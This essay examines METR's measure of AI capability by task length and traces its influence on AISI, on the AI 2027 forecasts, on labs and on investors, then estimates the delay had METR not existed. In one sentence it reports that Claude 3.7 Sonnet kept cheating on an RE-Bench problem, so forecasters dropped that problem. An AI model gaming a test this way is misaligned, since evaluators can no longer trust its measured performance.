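After METR published its method, AISI, a well-funded UK institute, applied it to its own tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which credits METR for the method, found that in early 2023 models succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that experts estimated would take them less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, models succeeded half the time on tasks estimated to take over an hour. The task length at which models succeed half the time doubled roughly every eight months, which AISI gave as an upper bound on the doubling time. The report also includes a result that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. On software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025.

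The institute made its eight-month estimate in November 2025, eight months after METR's paper. The institute had been testing models since November 2023 and already rated tasks by how long they take experts, so it could have drawn much the same chart earlier.

By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months since late 2024, now for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. It had by then timed experts on over a third of the tasks. Leaving out any one model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period. Two teams using different tasks in related fields got nearly the same rate, which is better evidence for the trend than any reanalysis of METR's data. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more,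 and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, so AISI, like METR, soon had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models.

Individuals have copied the approach too. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* borrows from METR's very short tasks to test knowledge of security commands, in formats such as filling in one missing part of a command. Some of its human times come from doing the tasks by hand, and the rest are estimates.

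A 2026 finding from AISI suggests that task difficulty might be measured without people, by counting the tokens an agent reads and writes, which are a good measure of the computing it uses. *More compute, more capability* compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, across 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of AISI's own. The tokens needed rose with human time by a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. The relationship is only approximate, because AISI's rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour implies a steeper rise.

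Tokens would still be a poor replacement for human time. A task has a token count only if some agent has already solved it, and that count falls as agents become more efficient, so the same task would seem shorter as models improved. AISI also needed human times to discover the relationship, and most of those came from METR.

Another group could have rebuilt the trend with identical tasks and human times and still published a much slower one, if it had given its agents too few tokens. An agent with a fixed token allowance runs out on the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the longest time horizon rose from about two hours to 14 hours, and the growth rate for models of the past year rose by about 60%. Kwa and colleagues had given their models enough tokens for success rates to level off.

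### Which contributions were cheap to replace

Another group would not have had to invent the idea of measuring AI by task length, because Ngo and others had already published it. Developing the formal measure would have taken little more work, because METR got similar horizons even with rough shortcuts.

The cost of finding out how long tasks take people depends on the accuracy needed. OpenAI's ratings were free and accurate enough to show exponential growth, which is all a lab would need to start thinking in task lengths. But they gave a doubling time of 70 days instead of 143, which halves the forecast time to any milestone, so they were not accurate enough for forecasting. Correcting that error requires timed attempts on varied tasks, which cost METR something like $1.5 million and took at least a year.

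Extending the trend back to 2019 cost METR little, since its staff wrote and timed the short tasks themselves. The extension would still have been hard for others to reproduce, because OpenAI had already withdrawn some of the old models. The public SWE-bench results that METR reused start in late 2023, and the UK institute's hacking series starts earlier that year. A trend built from either would have covered two years or less when METR published.

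Keeping the series up to date was, over time, the most expensive part of METR's work to replace. The roughly 1,000 runs METR makes for each new model are affordable, but anyone maintaining the series also has to keep writing and timing longer tasks as models succeed at the old ones. The UK institute could pay for that, but it has limited its published series to hacking. Epoch AI's working habits suited the job, but it chose to use METR's figures.

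The most likely substitute in 2025 was therefore a steep line through about a year of SWE-bench results. Those results would not have shown whether the trend was older than the benchmark.

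## How forecasters and labs took up the measure, and what those involved say

Forecasters were using METR's trend within weeks. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over a leading lab's programming in 2027 and progress then speeds up sharply. The project named the scenario after the year its forecasts favoured. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Eli Lifland was the project's forecaster and Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR, so a METR employee contributed to the best-known early use of the trend.

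### Ten doublings from fifteen minutes

One of their two methods extends METR's trend to the task length a superhuman coder would need. They started at 15 minutes, the length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time. Jurkovic's central guess for the end point was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours, which is a thousand times as long and takes ten doublings to reach. The arrival date then depends on how long each doubling takes and whether doublings get shorter.

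Lifland and Jurkovic weighed several doubling times, all from METR's paper, and settled on 4.5 months. Counting ten doublings from March 2025 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Ten equal doublings | Ten doublings, each 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's tasks, 2019 to 2025 | January 2031 | End of 2028 |
| 4.5 months | Lifland and Jurkovic's compromise | December 2028 | August 2027 |
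| 3.5 months | METR's tasks, 2024 onward | February 2028 | Early 2027 |
| 2.5 months | SWE-bench Verified | April 2027 | July 2026 |

They thought each doubling of task length was about as likely to take less time than the last as to take the same time, because people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day ones. Their full simulation used ranges instead of single numbers and allowed about four more months to make the system fast and cheap enough. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, though Lifland's 80% range ran to 2039.

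The last row, the steep line that anyone could have drawn from public data, gives the earliest dates, and METR's six-year trend gives the latest. With only the public data, the AI 2027 team could still have arrived at 2027 or an even earlier year, but they could not have had the evidence for caution that METR's six-year trend provides.

Lifland set the end point at ten years of work, rather than a month and a half, with an upper bound of 1,200 years. The AI Futures Project explained that he doubted METR's tests were a good proxy for real work, and thought AI might need an absurdly long horizon on them to manage projects of a few months in a company. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, compared with ten to reach a month and a half. The extra six add more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but less than eight months if each takes 10% less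 time than the last. Two people whose end points differed 80-fold could therefore agree about the year, but much of that agreement comes from assuming that progress accelerates, and METR had only a few data points from 2024 and early 2025 to support that assumption.

### The second method's debt to METR

The AI Futures Project wrote that other forecasting approaches had also peaked in 2027, but the main one was not fully independent of METR's work. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR wrote and later included in its time-horizon collection. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because agents could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it.

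The median person scored 0.12 on these problems after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI score was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI would reach 1.5, a score better than about 95% of human attempts. A curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates.

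| Gap | How they sized it | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | METR's horizons and doubling time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | Trends on METR's tasks | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | How far RE-Bench scores drop when agents can't pick their best of several attempts | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | Overlap with the other gaps | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
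| Skills specific to one lab | How quickly developers can specialize a model | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Past falls in AI prices | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | A general allowance | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The first three rows are based on METR's data. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but those rows account for 27 of Lifland's 42.5 months, 22 of Jurkovic's 32.6 and 42 of FutureSearch's 74.6. The starting point also comes from METR, and four of the gaps come from the RE-Bench paper. The two methods therefore share most of their evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it seems.

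The forecasters relied on METR for more than its time-horizon paper. An early outline of their method already listed "time horizon as measured by human time spent" as a gap, and in it they complained that there was little data on how fast AI crosses such gaps. They wanted the number before they had a good source for it. Without the March paper, they would still have had RE-Bench but would have guessed the largest row of the table. The method would have had no starting point if METR had never existed.

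Forecasters also reached different conclusions from the same data. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method and praised its use of METR's "scaling law" of horizon growth, but gave a median date of January 2032. Most of the difference comes from the rows on feedback, cost and unknowns, which relied more on judgement than on measurement.

The AI 2027 team has also played down its reliance on METR. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an early attack, described people who already believed in very short timelines and were looking for a straight line on a graph to justify them. At least two of the scenario's writers replied that their predictions were not mainly based on METR's report. They had an interest in saying so, since the critic had attacked them along with the chart, and the table above makes the claim hard to accept for the published forecast.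 It may well be true of their beliefs, in which case METR gave the scenario its best argument but hardly changed its date. In 2026 the critic added a note conceding that the post looked wrong.

### Later forecasts

In May 2025 Lifland responded to feedback by moving his median from 2027 to 2029 under the trend method and from 2028 to 2030 under the RE-Bench method. A critic had also pointed out that the RE-Bench forecast conflicted with what METR's horizons implied for the same period. The team agreed that leaving RE-Bench out might be better, which would have made task length more important to the forecast.

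The team's next model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), came out that December. Among the ways to forecast, it includes considering all the arguments about whether current methods lack something essential, such as common sense or the ability to keep learning, and then making a judgment. Many people had been forecasting this way, and anyone could do so without METR's work. The project preferred to use a measured trend. According to Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, it called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

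Other praise comes from METR's own staff and carries less weight. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2026 forecasts started from METR's horizons, described human time on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) as the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, and disclosed in the same sentence that she works at METR. Joel Becker of METR told the podcast Latent Space that he had believed in the seven-month doubling time until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came in well above the trend line. Jurkovic, Cotra and Becker all changed or built forecasts because of the measure, but since all three work at METR, their examples are weak evidence of its influence elsewhere.

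Outsiders' comments suggest that METR's task-length chart has been influential. Witkin, who thinks the chart nearly worthless, quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. An interview with Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, was titled *The most important graph in AI right now*. *How to game the METR plot*, whose writer was tired of the conclusions people drew from the chart, still credits it with shifting attention from accuracy to long tasks.

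### Hours in OpenAI's own reports

Labs quote METR's figures in the system cards they publish with new models, and OpenAI has also described AI progress in terms of task length. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), the company wrote that AI had gone in recent years from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour. It expected that systems would soon be able to do tasks that take days or weeks, and admitted that it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks that take centuries.

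OpenAI did not mention METR there, but it fairly clearly drew on METR's work. OpenAI's published time bands grouped together all tasks under 15 minutes, and nothing it had released showed a model working at the scale of seconds. METR's chart did, because METR had written tasks short enough for GPT-2. OpenAI also limited its claim to software engineering, as METR does. Someone at the company could have compiled the same history from private data, but the simpler explanation is that whoever wrote the claim had METR's chart in mind.

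In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents by how long each would have taken a person. An AI classifier estimated those times and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and points on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success generally rose from January to July in several of the time bands, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months had needed at least one human intervention.

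OpenAI also included task length in a company goal. It announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI followed up on 18 November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in which it estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. This fits the weak link between hours and success that OpenAI had already seen with deep research.

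OpenAI did not convert these rates into a horizon, but METR's shortcut for single scores, which uses a factor of 1.8, gives a rough estimate. If a two-to-four-hour task counts as 2.8 hours, then 23% in March corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 41 minutes, and 46% in October to about 2 hours 20 minutes. That is a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. However, METR's November measurements put the leading models at about a working week, some 17 times the October estimate. Two points from one band are weak evidence for a growth rate, and researchers probably hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. Still, OpenAI's data and METR's seem to show a similar pace at different levels, as one would expect from Naam's comparison of the two.

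### Where the bands came from

Before METR's paper, OpenAI was already sorting tasks by the hours they take people. It did so for SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and in February 2025 for deep research, a product it advertised as doing "in tens of minutes what would take a human many hours". Like OpenAI's charts, the 2026 reports use estimates of how long people take, rather than measured times.

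A few features look more like METR's work. The bands of two to four and four to eight hours each cover one doubling, as the steps on METR's axis do, while OpenAI's older bands covered two. This is a weak clue, since anyone who keeps halving an eight-hour day gets the same bands. The wording is a somewhat better clue. A caption in the September report describes results "broken out by time horizon", meaning the time a person would need, whereas Sam Altman could have meant how long the machine runs when he spoke of time horizons in 2024. Most importantly, OpenAI now tracks success at a given task length from month to month, which it had not done publicly before March 2025.

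The September report credits Epoch AI for its classification of research work, and the November report has a section on "OpenAI ECI", evidently the company's version of Epoch's capabilities index. The reports don't credit METR for either the time bands or the phrase. Perhaps OpenAI considered the bands its own, or human time had become such a common unit by then that nobody thought to cite a source for it. The evidence best fits an account in which OpenAI would have kept sorting tasks by hours without METR, but picked up from METR the habit of describing progress as growth in those hours.

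There is less evidence that Anthropic took up the measure after March 2025, though its safety policy had included expert hours long before then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public benchmarks with unpublished internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up its own development. Outsiders can't check the internal data, so a lab has reason to cite independent measurements even when it has plenty of its own.

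### The chart METR wanted before it had the data

METR had the idea of a trend line before it had the idea of measuring task length. Becker told Latent Space that an internal METR presentation from 2023 set out what the group hoped its research would become. One slide had a graph with "some measure of autonomous capabilities or dangerous capabilities" on the vertical axis and time, compute or some other resource on the horizontal axis, with scattered points rising to the right. He said many of METR's later projects were attempts to make this graph concrete. When METR plotted task length against release date, the trend was far straighter than the one on the slide.

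Becker joined METR after that presentation, so his account is secondhand, and he has reason to present a successful chart as the result of a plan. The account is still plausible because it doesn't flatter METR much. The slide left its most important axis blank, and METR took more than a year to fill it in, even though it wanted exactly this graph and did little except evaluate AI agents. Becker also said that task length was close to the first thing they tried, so most of that time presumably went into preparing tasks and timing people on them rather than searching for the right unit.

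David Rein, a METR researcher, told Filan (2026) in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that his colleagues Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the project. Rein explained his own motive in a conversation with Barnes, reproduced in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. He had written GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and had seen how quickly such tests become too easy for models. He was also convinced that GPT-2 was much worse than GPT-3.5 in some important sense, and wanted a single axis that could show the difference.

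Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI and in 2022 founded the group that became METR, had a different reason. By her account, people could not agree on what existing models could do, let alone what would come next. Benchmarks suggested that models had reached PhD level, but the same models were little help with actual work.

She also criticized how other groups choose tasks. Many benchmark makers choose tasks that are cheap to test and that current models fail. This selects for unusual weaknesses, so scores shoot up as soon as developers train for them. Barnes wanted tasks chosen without regard to what current models get wrong, which should give a steadier trend. If she is right, a trend built from other people's benchmarks would have been jumpier and less convincing, even with human times attached. METR's own collection doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since it needed tasks that computers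 could grade.

Rein and Barnes gave these reasons after the chart had made METR famous, and people tend to remember their own motives as tidier than they were. Barnes talked about giving the world a better understanding of AI, and neither she nor Rein mentioned wanting to change how labs measure their models.

### What the labs already believed

The strongest claim that METR had little effect on labs comes from someone who wrote as a lab employee in an online discussion. A reader had worried that METR had chosen close to the worst possible target for labs to compete on, because it rewards AI that works independently for long periods on the tasks involved in building better AI. The commenter replied that outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks, since hundreds of millions of ordinary users neither know nor care about the scores. Labs have reasons to care about long tasks and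 about automating AI research, the commenter wrote, but "the METR benchmark has nothing to do with it."

The dates support the reply, though a lab employee has an obvious interest in describing the company's priorities as its own. OpenAI and Anthropic were both measuring work in hours before METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues suggested that one reason progress had sped up since 2024 was that labs had begun training models to take many actions in a row. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project also wrote that companies had started deliberately working on long tasks. The companies can't have got that idea from a chart METR had published a few weeks earlier.

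The reply is about what labs train for, though, not how they describe their progress to the public. A company can work on long tasks for commercial reasons and still take its terms from METR, as OpenAI seems to have done in November 2025.

In the same discussion, a METR researcher who had worked on the original paper said, as a personal view, that the chart was meant for the public. Labs already believed that AI might soon improve itself and were openly working toward it, the researcher said, but the public did not believe it. METR wanted to tell the public what the labs already thought, so that policymakers could use the information and companies could write better safety policies. The researcher, assessing their own work, judged the project's overall effect to be strongly positive. But the account implies that the labs learned little from the chart, since it confirmed what they already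 believed.

### Investors

The critics' main complaint is that the public was not the chart's main user. One critic, who had written a task for METR's collection and worked on several other capability tests, now felt less proud of that work. This critic pointed to a January 2026 essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. "If there's one exponential curve to bet on", they wrote, it is how well agents do at long tasks. They projected from METR's seven-month doubling time that agents could reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. An article in *The Atlantic* had used the chart as evidence that AI is not a financial bubble.

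The critic argued that AI companies and their investors gain from such information, while everyone else bears the risk. The critic also compared METR's chart to Moore's law, which the chip industry came to treat as a schedule. Chip companies invested to keep up with the curve, which kept it going. METR's chart could have the same effect even if no lab ever trained on METR's tasks.

One of the Latent Space hosts told Becker that METR's chart was probably the one he saw quoted most in investment decks. The podcast's introduction said that millions of people had seen misleading posts about the chart, while its makers' corrections had 69,000 views. *How to game the METR plot* suggests, based only on anecdotes, that the chart may have influenced significant investment decisions.

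In response to the worry about labs, the METR researcher said that if the chart had mostly driven investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models work more independently, corporate customers would be choosing models by their horizons, and plans aiming for a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter would have leaked. As far as the researcher knew, none of this had happened. The researcher also thought the comparison with Moore's law was weak, because a chip company can plan its next generation of chips, but planning for a particular time horizon is much harder.

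METR had tried to limit the hype. It did not colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard, and it kept many tasks private and discussed risks in the paper. It could also have released numbers less often, sought less publicity or made a worse benchmark, but the researcher found none of these appealing. This defence is reasonable for labs but applies much less to investors, who don't need METR's advice or a 16-hour target to put more money into AI.

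Witkin, by contrast, thinks the chart had influence it did not deserve, because METR's human times come from a small group recruited through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour, which rewards working slowly. METR had also divided its tasks by how closely they resemble messy real work, and no model had passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argued that this result should have been the main one, and that it would never have become famous. METR did not comment on the piece before it appeared.

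Witkin was right that mixing people from one professional network makes the human times hard to generalize, and METR's own comparison of contractors with project maintainers shows how much those times depend on who is timed. But Witkin also expected errors in the times to make the doubling time very uncertain, and the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's later check.

### Blame and counterfactuals

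If labs would have trained for long tasks anyway, METR deserves little credit for getting them to take such tasks seriously, and equally little blame for speeding up their work. It can't have caused the growth it first reported, because every model in the original paper came out before the paper did. Growth since then has not obviously sped up. METR's tasks gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 until the paper, and the November 2026 measurements give 3.6 months. The first figure comes from a handful of models and the second from a different set of tasks, so the comparison could miss a modest effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

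The case is less clear for investors and the public. METR's defence depends on labs already knowing what the chart showed and the public not knowing it, and investors are somewhere in between. They hear a great deal from labs, but labs are also selling something, so an independent nonprofit's chart gives investors a better reason to believe them. If METR made policymakers take AI seriously several months earlier, it probably did the same for some venture capitalists, and METR's supporters have to count both effects even if they like the second less.

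However, investors had other charts to choose from. They were already putting huge sums into AI before March 2025, based on revenue, compute and benchmark scores, and Sequoia's essay could have used another rising trend. Policymakers who wanted to know how soon AI might do a day's work without supervision had far fewer sources. If that difference is real, it strengthens the case for crediting METR, but nobody has measured how much either group relied on the chart.

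## How long adoption would have been delayed, and how to divide the credit

For a century, historians and sociologists have studied how often people make the same discovery independently. Their results are a starting point for guessing how soon someone else would have done METR's work, but the best-known ones make rivals look more common than they are.

### How often discoverers have rivals

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor. In a standard example, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray in 1876, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025).

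The sociologist Robert Merton had assembled 264 such cases by 1961, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining, and METR's absence would have caused little delay.

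But a list of shared discoveries shows only that independent discovery is possible, not how common it is, because it leaves out the discoveries that weren't shared. Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?*, a survey of the research, and collects studies that counted both kinds. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5% of projects would end that way. Of 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 5.6% appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced, and Clancy thinks even that is too high. Among 6.3 million successful US patent applications, at most 0.02% led to a formal dispute over who had invented something first.

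The cleanest data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They have to upload each finished structure to a public database before publishing, and the database hides it until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a second team had uploaded the same or a very similar protein during that hidden period. They found 1,611 such races, which involved 5% of the 67,297 projects. This method also catches losing teams that gave up without publishing, which a search of journals would miss. The scientists they surveyed estimated the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

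None of these figures shows how long it would typically have taken someone else to make the same discovery. Hill and Stein could only count rivals who finished within months of each other, and the study of technical terms only counted rivals within the same year. Clancy therefore extrapolated that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%.

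### Why the famous cases mislead

Ideas that look important attract more researchers. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Famous discoveries are therefore the most likely to have had rivals, and a list of them makes other discoveries look more replaceable than they are. Clancy concludes that the fragile ideas are "important in retrospect but not in prospect".

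Labs and governments had said publicly that they wanted to forecast what AI agents would be able to do, so the problem looked important before METR proposed its measure. But few people expected the answer to be the hours of human work a task takes, and OpenAI had just found that economic value predicted success better.

Merton himself wrote, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if a funder cut the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. His warning applies to METR's case because only a handful of organizations were testing AI agents on long tasks in early 2025.

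Even a large and capable community can miss something for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking everyone in America who might know how to solve a certain problem. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Publication also creates a bias in the other direction, because the people most able to reproduce a result hear about it and do something else. Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race before uploading their structure took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams who lost afterwards, partly because they changed their projects to add something new. Epoch AI likewise took its time horizons from METR instead of producing its own. The lack of an independent rival to METR's chart since March 2025 is therefore very weak evidence that none would have appeared without METR's.

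People can also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. An INSEAD Knowledge article on "idea twins" notes that two people can have the same idea but reach it by different routes and describe it in different words. Under a strict definition, METR had no twin, while a loose one would count OpenAI's February 2025 chart of success by human hours. The requirements for a comparable substitute fall between these definitions.

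### A discovery as time gained

According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom values a discovery for making information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, getting the answer earlier hardly matters, and later people or machines may be better equipped to find it. Bostrom suggests working on AI safety questions first because their timing matters a lot.

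A forecast loses its value when the date it concerns arrives. METR's original type of task collection also had a short useful life. Less than 14 months after publishing the paper, METR warned that it could not reliably measure the newest models. Someone who copied the method two years late would have needed much longer tasks from the start.

The reading group's summary adds a complication called replaceability. A person who solves a problem early frees someone else to work on something different, so the full effect includes that other work. METR may have freed Epoch AI to spend late 2025 on its capabilities index instead of timing programmers. METR's own staff could also have done other useful work. Nobody can quantify these effects, and the estimates below leave them out.

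The delay also has to include the time forecasters would have taken to notice someone else's result. Merton observed that scientists often publish something that goes unnoticed until someone else finds it again, and that duplicate discoveries are useful partly because they make it more likely that others will hear of the finding. Ngo's post on t-AGI was public for nearly two years before METR turned the idea into a chart. A blogger who plotted hours against release dates in mid-2025 might have been overlooked in the same way.

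### The likeliest substitute for each part

The table gives a rough delay, counted from March 2025, for each of METR's five contributions. The delays are judgements informed by what each candidate had already done by then.

| Contribution | Likeliest substitute | Delay without METR |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Ngo's post, or OpenAI's own sorting of tasks by hours | None |
| The formal measure | A statistician at Epoch AI or a lab | 0–3 months |
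| Human times | OpenAI's ratings for a rough version; the UK institute AISI for timed attempts | 0–3 months rough, 12–18 months timed |
| The trend back to 2019 | Epoch AI, using old and easy benchmarks | At least 12 months, possibly forever |
| The running series | Epoch AI | 6–24 months |

The estimated delay for the formal measure is short because the curve is standard and even crude shortcuts gave similar results. It is slightly above zero because someone still had to decide to fix the success rate and solve for task length. Neither OpenAI nor the UK institute had done this, though their data nearly allowed it.

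The range for timed attempts is based mostly on the UK's AISI. Eleven months after METR's paper, AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks, even with METR's method to build on. Without that method, AISI would probably have taken longer and might have timed experts only on hacking tasks.

The trend back to 2019 is the part of METR's work that could have been lost for good, because OpenAI had already withdrawn some of the early models. But forecasters could have managed without it, because a trend from 2023 onward is enough to show a growth rate.

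Epoch AI had the right habits for producing the running series and already compared models from many companies. The upper end of the range allows for the chance that Epoch would have been satisfied with an index in points and added hours only when readers asked.

Merton thought that if a scientist of genius had never lived, many lesser scientists would between them have made the same discoveries. Replacing METR's work on the chart would probably also have taken several contributors: OpenAI for the ratings, a statistician for the curve, and Epoch for the list of models. Somebody would still have had to combine these, so the whole chart would have been delayed longer than its easiest parts.

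### An expected delay of about a year

Three cases cover most of what could have happened. In the fast case, someone fits a line to the public SWE-bench results and forecasters adopt it after 3 months. In the middle case, an organization such as AISI or Epoch AI times people on a varied set of tasks and publishes a trend after 12 months. In the slow case, the field gets used to dollars or index points, and a measure in hours catches on only after 24 months.

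Assume that the fast case has a probability of 40%, the middle case 35% and the slow case 25%. These inputs are assumptions, and the expected delay follows from them:

0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 12 + 0.25 × 24 = 1.2 + 4.2 + 6.0 = 11.4 months

More than half of the total comes from the slow case, although it is the least likely of the three. Changing the inputs shows the same thing:

| Change to the assumptions | Expected delay |
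|---|---|
| None | 11.4 months |
| The fast substitute arrives at once | 10.2 months |
| The fast substitute takes 6 months | 12.6 months |
| 10 percentage points move from the slow case to the fast one | 9.3 months |
| 20 percentage points move from the fast case to the slow one | 15.6 months |
| The slow case takes 36 months | 14.4 months |

METR's credit depends mostly on how likely it is that nobody else would have measured AI agents by task length for a long time, which is also the hardest thing to find evidence about. Whether a blogger would have needed three months or six makes little difference.

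The fast substitute was possible before METR published its paper. OpenAI released its time ratings in August 2024, but nobody seems to have published a trend from them in the seven months before the paper. The probability of that is about 30% if there was a 40% chance of someone publishing one in every three months, and about 74% if the average wait was two years. Seven months with no published trend is therefore about two and a half times as likely in the slow case as in the fast one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public results covered a shorter period in 2024 and o1, the strongest model in the series, arrived only that December. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the fast case deserves a probability above 40%.

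Base rates suggest a longer delay even more strongly. An average wait of 11.4 months implies a steady chance of discovery of about 65% a year, more than 20 times the 2–3% in Clancy's survey. At Clancy's 10% a year for important ideas, the average wait would be over nine years. That seems far too long for METR's chart, because several well-funded bodies were already recording how long AI tasks take people, and the crude version took only a spreadsheet. But if a substitute would have appeared within weeks, the race was closer than almost any that researchers have counted.

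A delay of roughly 8 to 16 months seems fair for forecasters. The delay would probably have been shorter for labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing tasks in expert hours, and only the habit of tracking growth in those hours seems to have come from METR. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for the same three cases, the expected delay for labs is 5.4 months.

### A year in doublings

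If task length doubles every seven months, a one-year delay is 1.7 doublings, so agents would have been able to do tasks a little over three times as long by the time the substitute appeared. If it doubles every four months, the delay is three doublings and the tasks would have been eight times as long.

The choice between these rates depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) switched to the larger task collection, which left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With models up to April 2026 included, METR's fits gave about 188 and 129 days, according to Poleg. Time horizons double 1.9 times a year on the longer trend and 2.8 times on the recent one.

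The recent trend is the better guide here because it covers the months that forecasters would have missed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the time horizon METR measured grew by a factor of 8 to 13, or three to four doublings, depending on whether publicly available tasks are included. Forecasters who saw their first time-horizon chart in early 2026 would have gone from hardly thinking about AI ability in hours to seeing a horizon of about a working day.

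Uncertainty about the delay also matters more than the average suggests. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold during the delay in the fast case, 8-fold in the middle case and 64-fold in the slow case. The average number of doublings is 2.85, which gives a 7-fold increase, but the average increase across the three cases is about 19-fold. Someone who worries mainly about the world being badly surprised should give the slow case more weight than its 25% probability.

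### The substitute could have had a different slope

The delay estimate treats a substitute as equal to METR's chart once it arrives, but it could easily have sent forecasters a different message.

In a discussion of METR's results in spring 2025, one commenter imagined that OpenAI had let METR test o3 when the company announced it on 20 December 2024, instead of four months later. The commenter counted 98 days between the announcements of the first o1 model and o3, and took their horizons to be about 40 minutes and an hour and a half, a 2.25-fold rise. A line through those two points doubles about every 84 days, which is a 5.7-fold rise every seven months, compared with twofold on METR's trend. Someone who trusted that line would have expected a public model with a horizon of 4.6 hours by early May 2025. Nothing close to that existed, so they would have concluded that progress had suddenly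 fallen far behind schedule.

One of METR's researchers replied that METR plots models by their public release dates, so the test date doesn't affect a model's position on the chart. The researcher added that two points are too few because a company's release schedule or a model's fit with METR's software can shift a single result by a couple of months or a factor of two. Another participant doubted that the o3 of December was the same model METR tested in April. These replies defend METR's chart well, but a substitute group that started late, with only a few recent models and no long record, would have been exposed to the same noise.

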